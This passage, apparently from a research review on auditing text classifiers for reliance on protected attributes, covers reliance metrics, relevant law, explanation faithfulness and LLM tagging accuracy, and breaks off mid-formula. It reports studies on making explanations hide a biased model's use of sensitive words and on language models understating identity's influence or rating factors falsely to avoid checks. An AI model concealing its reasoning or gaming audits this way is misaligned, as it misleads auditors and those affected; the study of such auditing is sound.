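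Some clues to protected attributes come from how a person writes rather than from individual words. In *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features*, Staufer varied the tone, spelling errors and local references in thousands of requests for job recommendations. Initial results show that these variations changed what language models recommended. Staufer did not assume that any variation belonged to a particular group, so the results do not establish discrimination. But if spelling errors lower a person's ranking, and people writing in a second language make more of them, a list of identity words would not reveal that disadvantage.

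### Why a flagged share is not an effect size

Even if a tagger recognised every proxy, the flagged share would not show how much the flagged words matter. Imagine two classifiers with equally long lists:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged words | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Flagged share | 10% | 10% |
| Texts that contain a flagged word | 1% | 90% |
| Average change in probability in those texts | 0.02 | 0.10 |
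| Average change over all texts | 0.0002 | 0.09 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. By this measure, classifier B relies on flagged words 450 times as much as classifier A, although both would get the same 10% in an audit. In 100,000 texts, the words have a barely noticeable effect on 1,000 of A's predictions and a substantial effect on 90,000 of B's.

An auditor can measure this average directly. For each text that contains a flagged word, the auditor runs the classifier again on a version without the flagged words, and then computes

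weighted reliance = ( |f(x₁) − f(x₁′)| + … + |f(x_N) − f(x_N′)| ) / N

where N is the number of texts, f(x) is the classifier's probability for the original text, and f(x′) is its probability for the version without flagged words. Texts with no flagged words add zero to the sum but still count towards N. The calculation should cover the whole collection, including texts that the classifier did not assign to the class.

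Where possible, replacing flagged words with neutral ones, such as "she" with "they" or "woman" with "person", is better than deleting them, because a deletion can change the output just by leaving a broken sentence. The auditor should also replace some ordinary words that are about as common as the flagged ones, to measure how much the probability changes when any word is replaced. If replacing ordinary words changes the probability by 0.08 on average, a change of 0.09 from replacing flagged words is not much evidence that the classifier relies on identity.

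This measure doesn't require correct labels, and it takes little computing time. Classifying all the biographies a second time would take about 15 minutes at the speed of NLPGuard's audit of the nurse classifier. Repeating the calculation for one category or one word at a time would show which words matter most.

Weighted reliance still does not measure harm. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the decision, but lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 does not. The auditor should therefore also report the share of texts whose label changes. Weighted reliance also ignores the direction of a change. If "she" raises the probability of "nurse" by 0.10 and "he" lowers it by 0.10, the classifier treats men and women differently. If both words raise it by 0.10, weighted reliance is the same but neither sex gains an advantage. Reporting the average signed change for each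 word would distinguish these cases.

### When is it right to use a group-linked word?

A large effect can still be justified, as when a classifier that detects attacks on religious groups uses the names of religions. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) proposes comparing how much a model relies on a piece of information with how much that information predicts.

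They tested four language models, which had to choose which of two simulated patients should get priority. Some of the fields describing a patient always predicted the patient's risk. Others were proxies, whose values differed on average between two groups that the models never saw. Because Wu and Xiao generated the data, they could decide whether the proxies predicted anything. They measured reliance as

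reliance = chance of choosing the patient with proxy values from one group − the same chance with values from the other group

and kept everything else about the two patients the same. For comparison, they made the same substitution in a simple statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, fitted to the same 80 example patients that the language models saw. If a language model relies on the proxies more than the regression does, the reliance is excessive. If it relies on them less, it is neglecting useful evidence.

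When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but the language models' was between 21 and 29 percentage points. As Wu and Xiao made the proxies more predictive, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, while the language models' hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance, for example, was 24 points when the right amount was zero and 21 points when the right amount was 23. An auditor who measured only how much the decisions changed would have treated these two results alike, although the first was almost entirely unwarranted and the second was about right.

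Accuracy did not reveal the difference either. In one set of tests, the models' reliance varied by 16.7 points while their accuracy varied by only about two. Three of the four models relied clearly more on the proxies when the categories were labelled "level 1" to "level 4" than when the same categories had arbitrary two-letter codes. The fourth model differed in the same direction, but this could have been due to chance.

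The language models in these experiments were given only a few numbers about each patient, and a BERT classifier trained on thousands of texts might adjust better to the evidence. The same comparison would work for texts. An auditor could train a simple reference classifier on the same labelled examples, replace the identity words in a set of texts, and compare how much the two classifiers' outputs change. If replacing "gay" lowers the audited classifier's toxicity score by 30 points and the reference classifier's by 5, the audited classifier relies on the word too much.

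The choice of examples is critical, however. More than half of the comments containing "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' training data were probably toxic, so a reference trained on them would also learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. The classifier's error would then match the reference, and the audit would miss it. The reference needs examples that resemble the texts the classifier will handle, with labels that do not share that prejudice.

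Wu and Xiao also leave open whether using a predictive proxy is fair or lawful. A decision-maker can be prohibited from using a field even if it improves a prediction.

### What the law prohibits

Greco and colleagues wrote in 2024 that upcoming laws would demand that "learning shall not be done on protected attributes". Neither of the two main laws they discuss, Britain's Equality Act and the European Union's AI Act, contains such a general ban.

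The *Equality Act 2010* regulates how people are treated, and defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than others "because of a protected characteristic". A hiring classifier that marks down CVs for containing the word "women" could lead an employer to do this. Statistical accuracy is generally no defence. The Act's definition of direct discrimination allows the defence that the treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim only for age. Setting different thresholds for men and women, which closed the gap in Cheng and colleagues' tests, could itself be direct discrimination if an employer used it to select applicants.

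Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, as the classifier that penalises part-time work may well do. Here the employer can defend the rule, for any of the characteristics covered, by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act requires evidence about outcomes and reasons that a word list cannot provide, so an employer could be liable even with a flagged share of zero.

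Ignoring a disability can be unlawful. The Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments when their practices put a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. If a classifier penalises gaps in employment, an employer may have to take into account that an applicant's gap was due to a disability. A system designed never to use information about disability could make this harder.

The European Union has moved towards allowing more use of sensitive data to find bias. Its AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process "special categories" of personal data for this purpose. These categories include race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An amendment adopted in July 2026 replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of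 other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest.

The processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Whoever does the processing must secure the data, limit their reuse, keep them from other parties, delete them once the bias is corrected, and record why they were needed. The ban on sharing could be a problem for an auditor who wants to send sentences about identifiable people to an outside company's language model for tagging.

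The permission already applies, but many of the duties start later. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, start on December 2, 2027. Article 4a does not oblige providers of other systems to look for bias.

A recruiter still may not prefer one religion over another. Greco and colleagues are right that the law restricts decisions based on protected attributes, and they note that European data protection law restricts the processing of sensitive data. But restricting such decisions is different from banning a classifier from learning protected attributes, and European law now explicitly allows auditors to use some of the data needed to test a classifier's outputs.

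### What output tests need, and what they leave out

Auditors who are allowed to use group labels may still not have them. An employer may know applicants' sex but not their religion or sexual orientation, and many people would rather not disclose these. A website's operator usually knows even less about commenters. Combining attributes also makes the groups smaller, so a test of how a classifier treats older disabled women may have too few cases to detect a difference.

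Swap tests avoid personal labels but need a list of words and suitable replacements. "Straight" is an obvious replacement for "gay", but "wheelchair", "pregnant" and "Ramadan" have no obvious replacements. A word-list audit can find identity words that influence the classifier and that nobody thought to include in the list, but it can't supply their replacements.

Output tests also don't show a developer what to change. In the CV example, the gap of 7.5 points between men and women could come from "part-time", from the names of universities or from many small differences in style. Krishna and colleagues' measure does better here because its weights show which words reveal gender. In their examples, the gender model gave weight to "social", "architecture" and "cheated" as well as to "she" and "her".

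Where group labels exist, an auditor can use them to trace a gap to particular words:

contribution of word w = (share of women's texts with w − share of men's texts with w) × average effect of w on the outcome

In the example, "part-time" occurs in 30% of women's CVs and 5% of men's, and lowers the chance of an interview by 30 percentage points. Its contribution is 0.25 × (−30), or −7.5 points, which is the entire gap. The formula assumes that a word has the same effect for both groups and that the effects of different words add up, so with a real classifier the contributions would match the gap only roughly. The formula ranks proxies and identity words together, without needing a tagger to recognise "part-time" as a word about women.

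## Do the top-ranked words show what the classifier uses?

A word-list audit assumes that attribution scores are faithful to what the classifier computed. The audit will report a problem that doesn't exist if "gay" gets a high score only because of a flaw in the explanation method, and it will miss a real problem if the classifier relies on "gay" but the method gives the word a low score. Sceptics doubt the assumption because explanation methods give conflicting results, and because developers can train a classifier so that its explanations hide the use of sensitive words.

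### The sceptics' case

The lists that Greco and colleagues made with Integrated Gradients and SHAP differed in 93 of 400 words, and the overlap does not show which list better reflects what the classifier uses. Close agreement between methods would not show that they are accurate either. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) trained a small network to predict LIME and SHAP scores from BERT's internal representations, and report more than 92% agreement. Because the network was trained to match the two methods, it will also reproduce their errors.

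Three groups showed that explanations can be made to mislead. LIME and SHAP both work by running the classifier on altered copies of an input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) wrapped a biased classifier in a "scaffold" that detects these copies and sends them to a harmless classifier. The explanations therefore describe the harmless classifier, even though the biased one still handles real inputs.

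Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, targeted attention weights, which De-Arteaga and colleagues had used to study gender bias in occupation classifiers. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − share of attention on forbidden words)

where λ sets the strength. In a simple classifier that separates surgeons from other physicians, the share of attention on gender words fell from 51.4% to 1.3%, while accuracy went from 96.3% to 96.2%. Without any gender words in the biographies, the same type of classifier reached only 93.8%, so the penalised one was evidently still using them. People who saw the manipulated explanations believed that gender played no part.

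In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) attacked six explanation methods at once, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They used tables of data about people, such as loan applicants, and penalised the model's gradient with respect to one sensitive column. That column dropped towards the bottom of all six methods' importance rankings, with little change in accuracy. On six measures of fairness, some models became fairer and others less fair, with no consistent pattern.

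This last result doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations were wrong. A model that stops using the "gender" column can get much of the same information from related columns, and a low score for "gender" is then correct. Dimanov and colleagues give a similar example, in which an imaginary model ignores age completely but accepts both of the deserving older people and rejects the only deserving young one. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a model that is unfair because it relies on proxies.

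All three attacks were also deliberate. A company that audits its own classifier to find mistakes has no reason to carry one out, but a supplier that has to pass a customer's audit might. Developers can cause a similar effect in good faith. Wang and colleagues penalised the scores of identity words to make hate speech classifiers fairer, using a penalty adapted from Dimanov and colleagues.

### A test on ordinary classifiers

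Wang and colleagues ran the largest test on text of how well explanations work when nobody has tried to falsify them. They used comments that mention black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews, taken from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They left out comments that insult a group by name, since a slur is fair evidence of toxicity. They trained two classifiers, BERT and its variant RoBERTa, and asked three small language models (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) whether each comment was toxic.

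For each prediction, they looked up the attribution scores of the identity words and kept the largest, ignoring signs in the comparison:

sensitive token reliance = a_j, for the identity word j with the largest |a_j|

If "black" scores 0.12 and "african" scores −0.20, the reliance is −0.20. They then measured how much the prediction depended on the group by swapping the identity words:

individual unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |

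Here f is the probability of the class the model predicted for the original text x, and x′ is the text with another group's words. Suppose a comment about Muslims gets a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and the versions about Christians and Jews get 0.60 and 0.70. The other two average 0.65, so the individual unfairness is 0.15.

If the explanations are useful, texts with high reliance should also have high unfairness. Wang and colleagues computed the correlation between the two for each combination of group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values, so even random scores would give a result slightly above zero (around 0.03 with about 1,000 predictions per combination).

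They tested 16 variants of explanation methods. Four of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, give a token one number for each dimension of its embedding, and the variants combine these numbers into a single score in different ways. The "mean" variants average them with their signs. The "L2" variants take the square root of the sum of their squares. With three dimensions scored 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the mean is 0, but the L2 score is about 0.65. The table gives the results for race in Civil Comments. The last column shows each variant's result in a deletion test, where a higher number means that masking the top-scoring tokens lowered BERT's probability more.

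| Variant | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Deletion test, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 | 4.37 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 | 4.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
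| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 4.72 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.68 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.89 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.44 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |
| Progressive Inference | not tested | 0.03 | not tested |

Occlusion and the L2 variants did well for both models, and the mean variants always did worse than their L2 counterparts. The pattern was similar for gender and religion, in the Jigsaw comments, and in a smaller sentiment test on 1,000 tweets. So some popular methods reveal little about a classifier's use of identity words, as the sceptics argue, but this isn't true of all of them.

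Even the best correlation, 0.66, means that reliance accounts for only about 44% of the variation in unfairness between texts, and a correlation of 0.32 means about 10%. Occlusion also has an advantage in this test because it does almost the same thing as the swap. It removes "black", while the swap replaces it with "white". The L2 variants don't have this advantage, so their success is more informative.

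Wang and colleagues think the mean variants fail because they depend on getting the direction of each word's influence right. But ordinary occlusion also has a sign and did nearly as well as its absolute version, so direction can't be the whole explanation. The mean variants probably also fail because hundreds of positive and negative numbers cancel, as in the example above.

### Deletion tests don't settle the choice of method

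Greco and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients over SHAP partly because deleting the words it ranked highest lowered the classifier's F1 faster. The last column of the table suggests that deletion tests are a poor guide to how a method treats identity words. On BERT, the mean variant of Integrated Gradients did more than twice as well as the L2 variant in the deletion test, but was worse at finding unfair predictions. Absolute occlusion had almost the lowest deletion score but the highest correlation.

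One reason is that insults can account for most of the effect of deleting words. Signed scores also have an advantage in deletion tests, because lowering the probability of "toxic" requires masking the words that raised it, and an unsigned score mixes these with words that lowered it.

The choice of Integrated Gradients also looks reasonable by the other measure. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, reached only 0.21 on BERT. But Greco and colleagues estimated SHAP values differently, so their SHAP scores may have been better.

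### Which variant NLPGuard uses

ferret, the library that supplied NLPGuard's Integrated Gradients, keeps the signs when it adds up the numbers for each token. A sum is just the mean multiplied by the number of dimensions, which is the same for every token, so both give the same ranking of words and the same correlation with unfairness. NLPGuard's scores therefore correspond to the mean variant, with a correlation of 0.45 on BERT, and not to the L2 variant with 0.57.

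The match may not be exact. The current source code may differ from the version Greco and colleagues used. However, ferret's documentation appears to list other ways of combining the numbers as planned features, which suggests that the sum was once the only option. The library also uses a row of padding tokens as the baseline, and Wang and colleagues may have used a different one.

Switching to L2 scores would create another problem because they are never negative and so, like absolute scores, can't show which class a word favours. Occlusion keeps the sign, and it did better than either variant of Integrated Gradients on BERT. It is slower because it runs the classifier again for every token. Wang and colleagues measured 0.33 seconds per text on BERT, compared with 0.064 for Integrated Gradients. At those speeds, explaining the 36,148 comments on which NLPGuard based its toxic list would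 take about 3.3 hours instead of 39 minutes, which is practical for most audits.

### From single texts to a ranked list

Wang and colleagues scored single predictions, but a word-list audit averages a word's scores over a corpus, which reduces random errors. If the errors in the scores for "gay" are typically 0.3 in a single text and are independent of each other, the error in an average over 25 texts is about 0.06. For a word that occurs only twice, NLPGuard's default minimum, it is still about 0.21. A list can therefore be more reliable than the single scores behind it for common words, but it is hardly more reliable for rare ones.

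Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. If a method always scores "gay" 0.1 too low, the average score will also be 0.1 too low. Wang and colleagues' results can't show how large such errors are, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also started from a fixed vocabulary of identity words, so their test never compared these words with the rest of the text, as a word-list audit must. A method might correctly show that "black" matters more in one comment than in another, but still rank it above insults that matter far more in both. For gender, at least, the exact vocabulary made little difference. When they reduced it from 222 words per gender to a few pronouns, the scores tracked unfairness almost as well as before.

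An auditor could test the ranked list more directly by computing the average effect of removing each word, whether or not it is an identity word, and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from Integrated Gradients. This needs no labels or word list. If testing the whole vocabulary is impractical, the auditor could test the 400 listed words and a random sample of the others.

### Comparing classifiers

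An auditor may also want to use flagged shares to pick the fairest of several classifiers. The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results on race in Civil Comments for six ways of retraining BERT and three ways of changing the prompt for Qwen3-4B. The gaps are differences between comments about black people and comments about white people, in percentage points. The last column is average individual unfairness, also in points.

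| Version | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap | False positive gap | False negative gap | Change under swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 78.4 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Balance the groups | 79.3 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| Balance groups and classes | 78.0 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| Add swapped copies | 76.8 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.5 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
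| Attention entropy (EAR) | 79.2 | 2.60 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.8 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 69.6 | 0.60 | 7.13 | 13.25 | 2.55 |
| Prompt with examples | 70.2 | 1.80 | 10.02 | 11.89 | 3.18 |
| "Imagine a world with no bias" | 71.2 | 0.85 | 4.03 | 11.62 | 2.98 |
| Instruction not to use stereotypes | 70.4 | 0.60 | 4.30 | 11.11 | 2.02 |

No prompt improved every measure, and neither did any BERT remedy. Among the prompts, the instruction not to use stereotypes came closest, improving three measures and leaving the accuracy gap unchanged, but for gender it widened the accuracy and false negative gaps.

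The average size of the scores on identity words did not reliably identify the fairest version, though some methods did well in some cases, such as L2 gradients for race and religion on BERT. But for the language models, running swaps on a first set of 200 to 500 texts perfectly predicted the ranking on other texts.

Explanation scores were no better than chance at predicting which version had the smallest gaps in accuracy or error rates. Direct fairness measures from the first set of texts were also no better than chance.

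NLPGuard compares retrained classifiers by flagged share, which resembles the use at which explanations failed. One advantage of the flagged share is that it depends only on how identity words rank against other words in the same classifier. Retraining can make all of a classifier's scores larger or smaller, which would distort a comparison of averages but would not change the ranking. It is uncertain how much this helps, because Wang and colleagues also tried normalising the scores and found that raw scores worked best.

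An auditor could test the flagged share in the same way, by computing it for several versions of a classifier and checking whether it ranks them in the same order as swaps do. Until someone does this, the drop from 93 to 37 flagged words in NLPGuard's toxicity classifier is weaker evidence of improvement than a direct test would be.

### Explanations as a training signal

Explanation scores did better as a guide for retraining. Wang and colleagues added their penalty on identity words to the training objective:

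L = L_task + α × L_debias

where L_task is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, L_debias is the average size of the scores on identity words, and α sets the balance between them. Dimanov and colleagues had tuned α for accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues also took measured fairness into account, and think this explains why their own results were better.

When the scores came from Integrated Gradients, the racial gap in BERT's false negative rates fell from 8.9 points to 2.1 in the best case, and accuracy dropped by about one point. But the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 point to more than 3.

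Combining remedies reduced the effect of swaps further. In one experiment on race, swaps changed the output by an average of about 1.5 points after a penalty based on gradient × input, 0.5 after training with swapped copies, and 0.001 after both. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the combined classifiers. This matters because a classifier that gave every text the same score would also pass a swap test.

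### Language models and people as judges of bias

An alternative to attribution scores is to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B about comments that mention race. They asked both Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model. They also asked each model to name the five words that most influenced the decision, and flagged a prediction if an identity word was among them. If a method works, swaps should change the flagged predictions more than the others.

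| Method | Predictions flagged | Average change under swap, flagged | Average change, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judges bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judges bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B names five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B names five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Top half by L2 gradient score | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's direct judgements were misleading, since the predictions it flagged were among the least affected by swaps. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the gradient scores separated the two groups far more clearly while flagging five times as many predictions. Both judges are small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might do better. The result also doesn't directly apply to NLPGuard, whose language model only has to recognise that "gay" refers to sexual orientation, not work out what influenced another program.

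Six people took part in a small trial of whether explanations help human auditors. They read 48 comments and saw highlighted words from several explanation methods. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table compares their ratings with the measured individual unfairness:

| Explanation shown | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
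|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient × input, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The explanation that people found easiest to interpret was one of the least helpful. Four of the six said that explanations without signs helped them more. With only 48 comments, many of the differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also don't report ratings from people who saw no explanation, so the trial doesn't show how much the highlighted words added to the text alone. The trial didn't include Integrated Gradients.

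### When the classifier is a language model

Many developers now ask a language model to label each text instead of training a classifier. The correlations for Qwen3-4B suggest that NLPGuard's scores would be of little use for such models. The mean variant of Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.04, about what random scores would give, while plain L2 gradients reached 0.32 and occlusion 0.27. The scores are also harder to compute. Integrated Gradients needed about 100 gigabytes of memory for this fairly small model. If a model runs only on a supplier's computers, an auditor usually can't compute gradients and has to use methods that need only the outputs, such as occlusion.

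Models that write out their reasoning before answering create a further difficulty. Wang and colleagues excluded them because the explanation methods attributed the predictions mainly to the reasoning rather than the original text. For example, a model might read a CV that mentions a child, write "the applicant may have limited availability", and then recommend rejection. The words "limited availability" would get a high score, but "child" might get a score near zero, even though the model would not have written the sentence without that word.

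An auditor can avoid this problem by removing "child" from the CV and letting the model write new reasoning. The reasoning can vary from run to run, so a single comparison is unreliable. The auditor would need about 400 runs of each version to detect a change in one CV's rejection rate from 50% to 60%. A ranked list needs only an average effect for each word, so the auditor could instead run many different CVs once or twice each.

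It would be much cheaper to ask the model which parts of the text influenced it, but models often leave out identity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested five recent models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. One of their four sets of questions was BBQ, a collection designed to reveal social bias. They divided each BBQ question into five factors, such as identity and qualifications, and the model rated the importance of each from 0 to 1 after answering. The researchers then altered one factor at a time, three times each, and recorded how often the answer changed. They scored the ratings as

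score = 1 − [ (p₁ − D₁)² + … + (p_m − D_m)² ] / m

where p is the model's rating for a factor, D is the share of alterations that changed the answer, and m is the number of factors. The average score on BBQ was 0.71, and the models often rated identity as less important than it was.

In one example, Helen does badly on the maths questions in a job interview, while John does well and gets the job. Asked who is good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John".

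| Factor | Model's rating | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 |
| Framing of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4.3, so the score is 1 − 4.3/5, or 0.14. Zhang and colleagues present this as a model hiding its reliance on gender, but the example does not clearly show this, because their test swaps the identities of the two people. If Helen now does well, the correct answer changes from "John" to "Helen", and an unbiased model would change its answer too. Behaviour also had no measured effect, which is odd because the answer should depend on who solved the problems. The automatic alterations may not always have changed what they were supposed to. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the results for single factors varied noticeably with how they altered the text.

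The argument about which factors to check doesn't depend on this example. An auditor with limited time might check only the factors that a model rates as important. Suppose altering a factor changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three alterations. An honest rating of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08, because three trials give only a rough estimate. A rating of 0 has no penalty, because the auditor never checks that factor. If the auditor instead chooses factors regardless of their ratings, a rating of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.33 when the factor is checked, so the honest rating does better.

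In simulations, a program that maximised its score falsely rated 37% of factors as zero when the chance of a check was proportional to the rating. When a tenth of the checks were made regardless of the ratings, about 98% of its ratings were truthful. Real language models made the same switch when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each choice, but much less when they had to work out the rewards themselves. Current models therefore probably don't leave out identity to avoid checks, though training that rewarded them under the proportional rule could teach them to.

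The same precaution is useful in a word-list audit. An auditor who runs further tests only on words from the ranked list will never test an identity word that the attribution scores missed or that a supplier concealed. To have a chance of finding such words, the auditor can reserve some tests for identity words chosen in advance, whether or not they are on the list.

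## Does a language model tag words as reliably as people do?

Wrong tags can make the flagged share wrong even if the ranked list reflects the classifier perfectly. Greco and colleagues checked their tagger on the 400 words that most strongly pushed Wikipedia comments towards the toxic class. They had two experts, a crowd of paid online workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo each sort these words, and also sorted them using a dictionary of 51 identity terms.

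The experts were members of the research team with a background in human-computer interaction and responsible AI. They read the Equality Act, agreed on how to apply it and then tagged the words separately. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each word, they chose one of the nine categories or "none of the above" and rated how strongly the word suggested toxic language. Greco and colleagues added 15 words with obvious ratings, such as "friendly", and excluded everyone who got them wrong. That left 246 people, and each word received about five votes. A word counted as flagged if the nine categories together received more votes than "none".

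| Tagger | Words flagged (of 400) | Kappa with expert 1 | Kappa with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 72 | – | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 66 | 0.81 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Dictionary | 9 | low | low |

Greco and colleagues concluded that the language model tags words better than crowdworkers do, and used it for all their later audits. But some of the difference may come from the instructions, because the model's prompts defined each category while the crowdworkers' question only named them. Most of the workers lived in the United States and had no particular reason to know that British law counts nationality as race. The trap words tested whether workers were paying attention, but not whether they understood the categories.

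### What Cohen's kappa measures

Simple agreement is a poor measure here because most of the words have nothing to do with protected attributes. A tagger that never flagged anything would agree with expert 1 on 328 of the 400 words, or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of words on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how many words each of them flags. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The tagger that never flags anything gets 0.

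Expert 1 flagged 18% of the words and the model flagged 23.25%. If they had chosen independently, both would have flagged 0.18 × 0.2325, or 4.2%, of the words, and neither would have flagged 0.82 × 0.7675, or 62.9%. Chance agreement is therefore 67.1%. A kappa of 0.67 means that their agreement exceeded chance by about two-thirds of the remaining 32.9 points, so they agreed on about 89% of the words, or 357.

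That leaves 43 disagreements, and from these one can work out how many words both flagged. If the number is x, expert 1 flagged 72 − x words alone and the model flagged 93 − x alone. Since 165 − 2x = 43, x is 61. The same calculation works for the other taggers:

| Tagger, compared with expert 1 | Shared words | Extra words | Missed words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 58 | 8 | 14 | 88% | 81% |
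| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61 | 32 | 11 | 66% | 85% |
| Crowdworkers | 53 | 55 | 19 | 49% | 74% |

Precision is the share of a tagger's flagged words that expert 1 also flagged, and recall is the share of expert 1's flagged words that the tagger also flagged. The calculation assumes that the kappas compare yes-or-no tags and that 0.67 is the model's agreement with expert 1. The figures support both assumptions, because no whole number of shared flagged words gives a kappa of 0.67 with a coder who flagged 66 words, or 0.56 with one who flagged 72.

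The model found slightly more of expert 1's words than expert 2 did, but it also flagged four times as many words that expert 1 had not. It does worse against expert 2, with 51 shared words, a precision of 55% and a recall of 77%. Together, the three kappas show that 28 to 32 of the model's 93 words were flagged by neither expert. These may include proxies such as "headscarf", which a strict reading of the Act would leave out. If so, the model was applying a broader rule than the experts, and a clearer prompt might remove much of the difference.

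The comparison covers one model, one basic set of prompts and one list of words from one toxicity classifier. The experts had agreed on their approach beforehand, so their kappa of 0.81 shows that two people can apply the same rule consistently. Two lawyers working from the Act alone might have agreed less. A kappa for yes-or-no tags also doesn't measure whether the model chose the right category, which matters when an auditor counts the words for each attribute.

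### How tagging errors change the flagged share

The model's tags give a flagged share of 23%, and expert 1's give 18%. The difference is smaller than the number of errors suggests, because the 11 missed words cancel 11 of the 32 extra ones. In general,

flagged share = θ × r + (1 − θ) × e

where θ is the true share of protected words, r is the tagger's recall and e is its false positive rate, the share of other words that it wrongly flags. Taking expert 1 as correct, r is 61/72, or 0.847, and e is 32/328, or 0.098. The formula then gives 0.18 × 0.847 + 0.82 × 0.098, which is the 23.25% that the model reported.

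False positives matter more when protected words are rare. If only 4% of the words in a list were protected, a tagger with the same error rates would flag 12.8% of them, more than three times the true share.

An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

θ = (flagged share − e) / (r − e)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a language model's judgments of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a sample that people checked, the model found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. The correction assumes that these error rates hold for all 65,704 pairs. It gives a negative estimate if the model labels fewer pairs as similar than its false positive rate alone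 would produce, in which case the researchers set the estimate to zero.

Greco and colleagues' audits show that an auditor can't measure a tagger's error rates on one list and use them to correct another. The tagger's false positive rate on the toxic list was 9.8%. At that rate, it would flag about 39 words on a list of 400 that contained no protected words. It flagged fewer than that on the lists for attorneys, physicians and journalists, so its false positive rate must be lower on those lists, perhaps because insults are harder to sort than words about work.

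### Correcting the share with a hand-coded sample

It is safer to have a person tag a random sample from each list and to estimate the error directly. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few human labels with many from a model:

corrected share = h + λ × (M − m)

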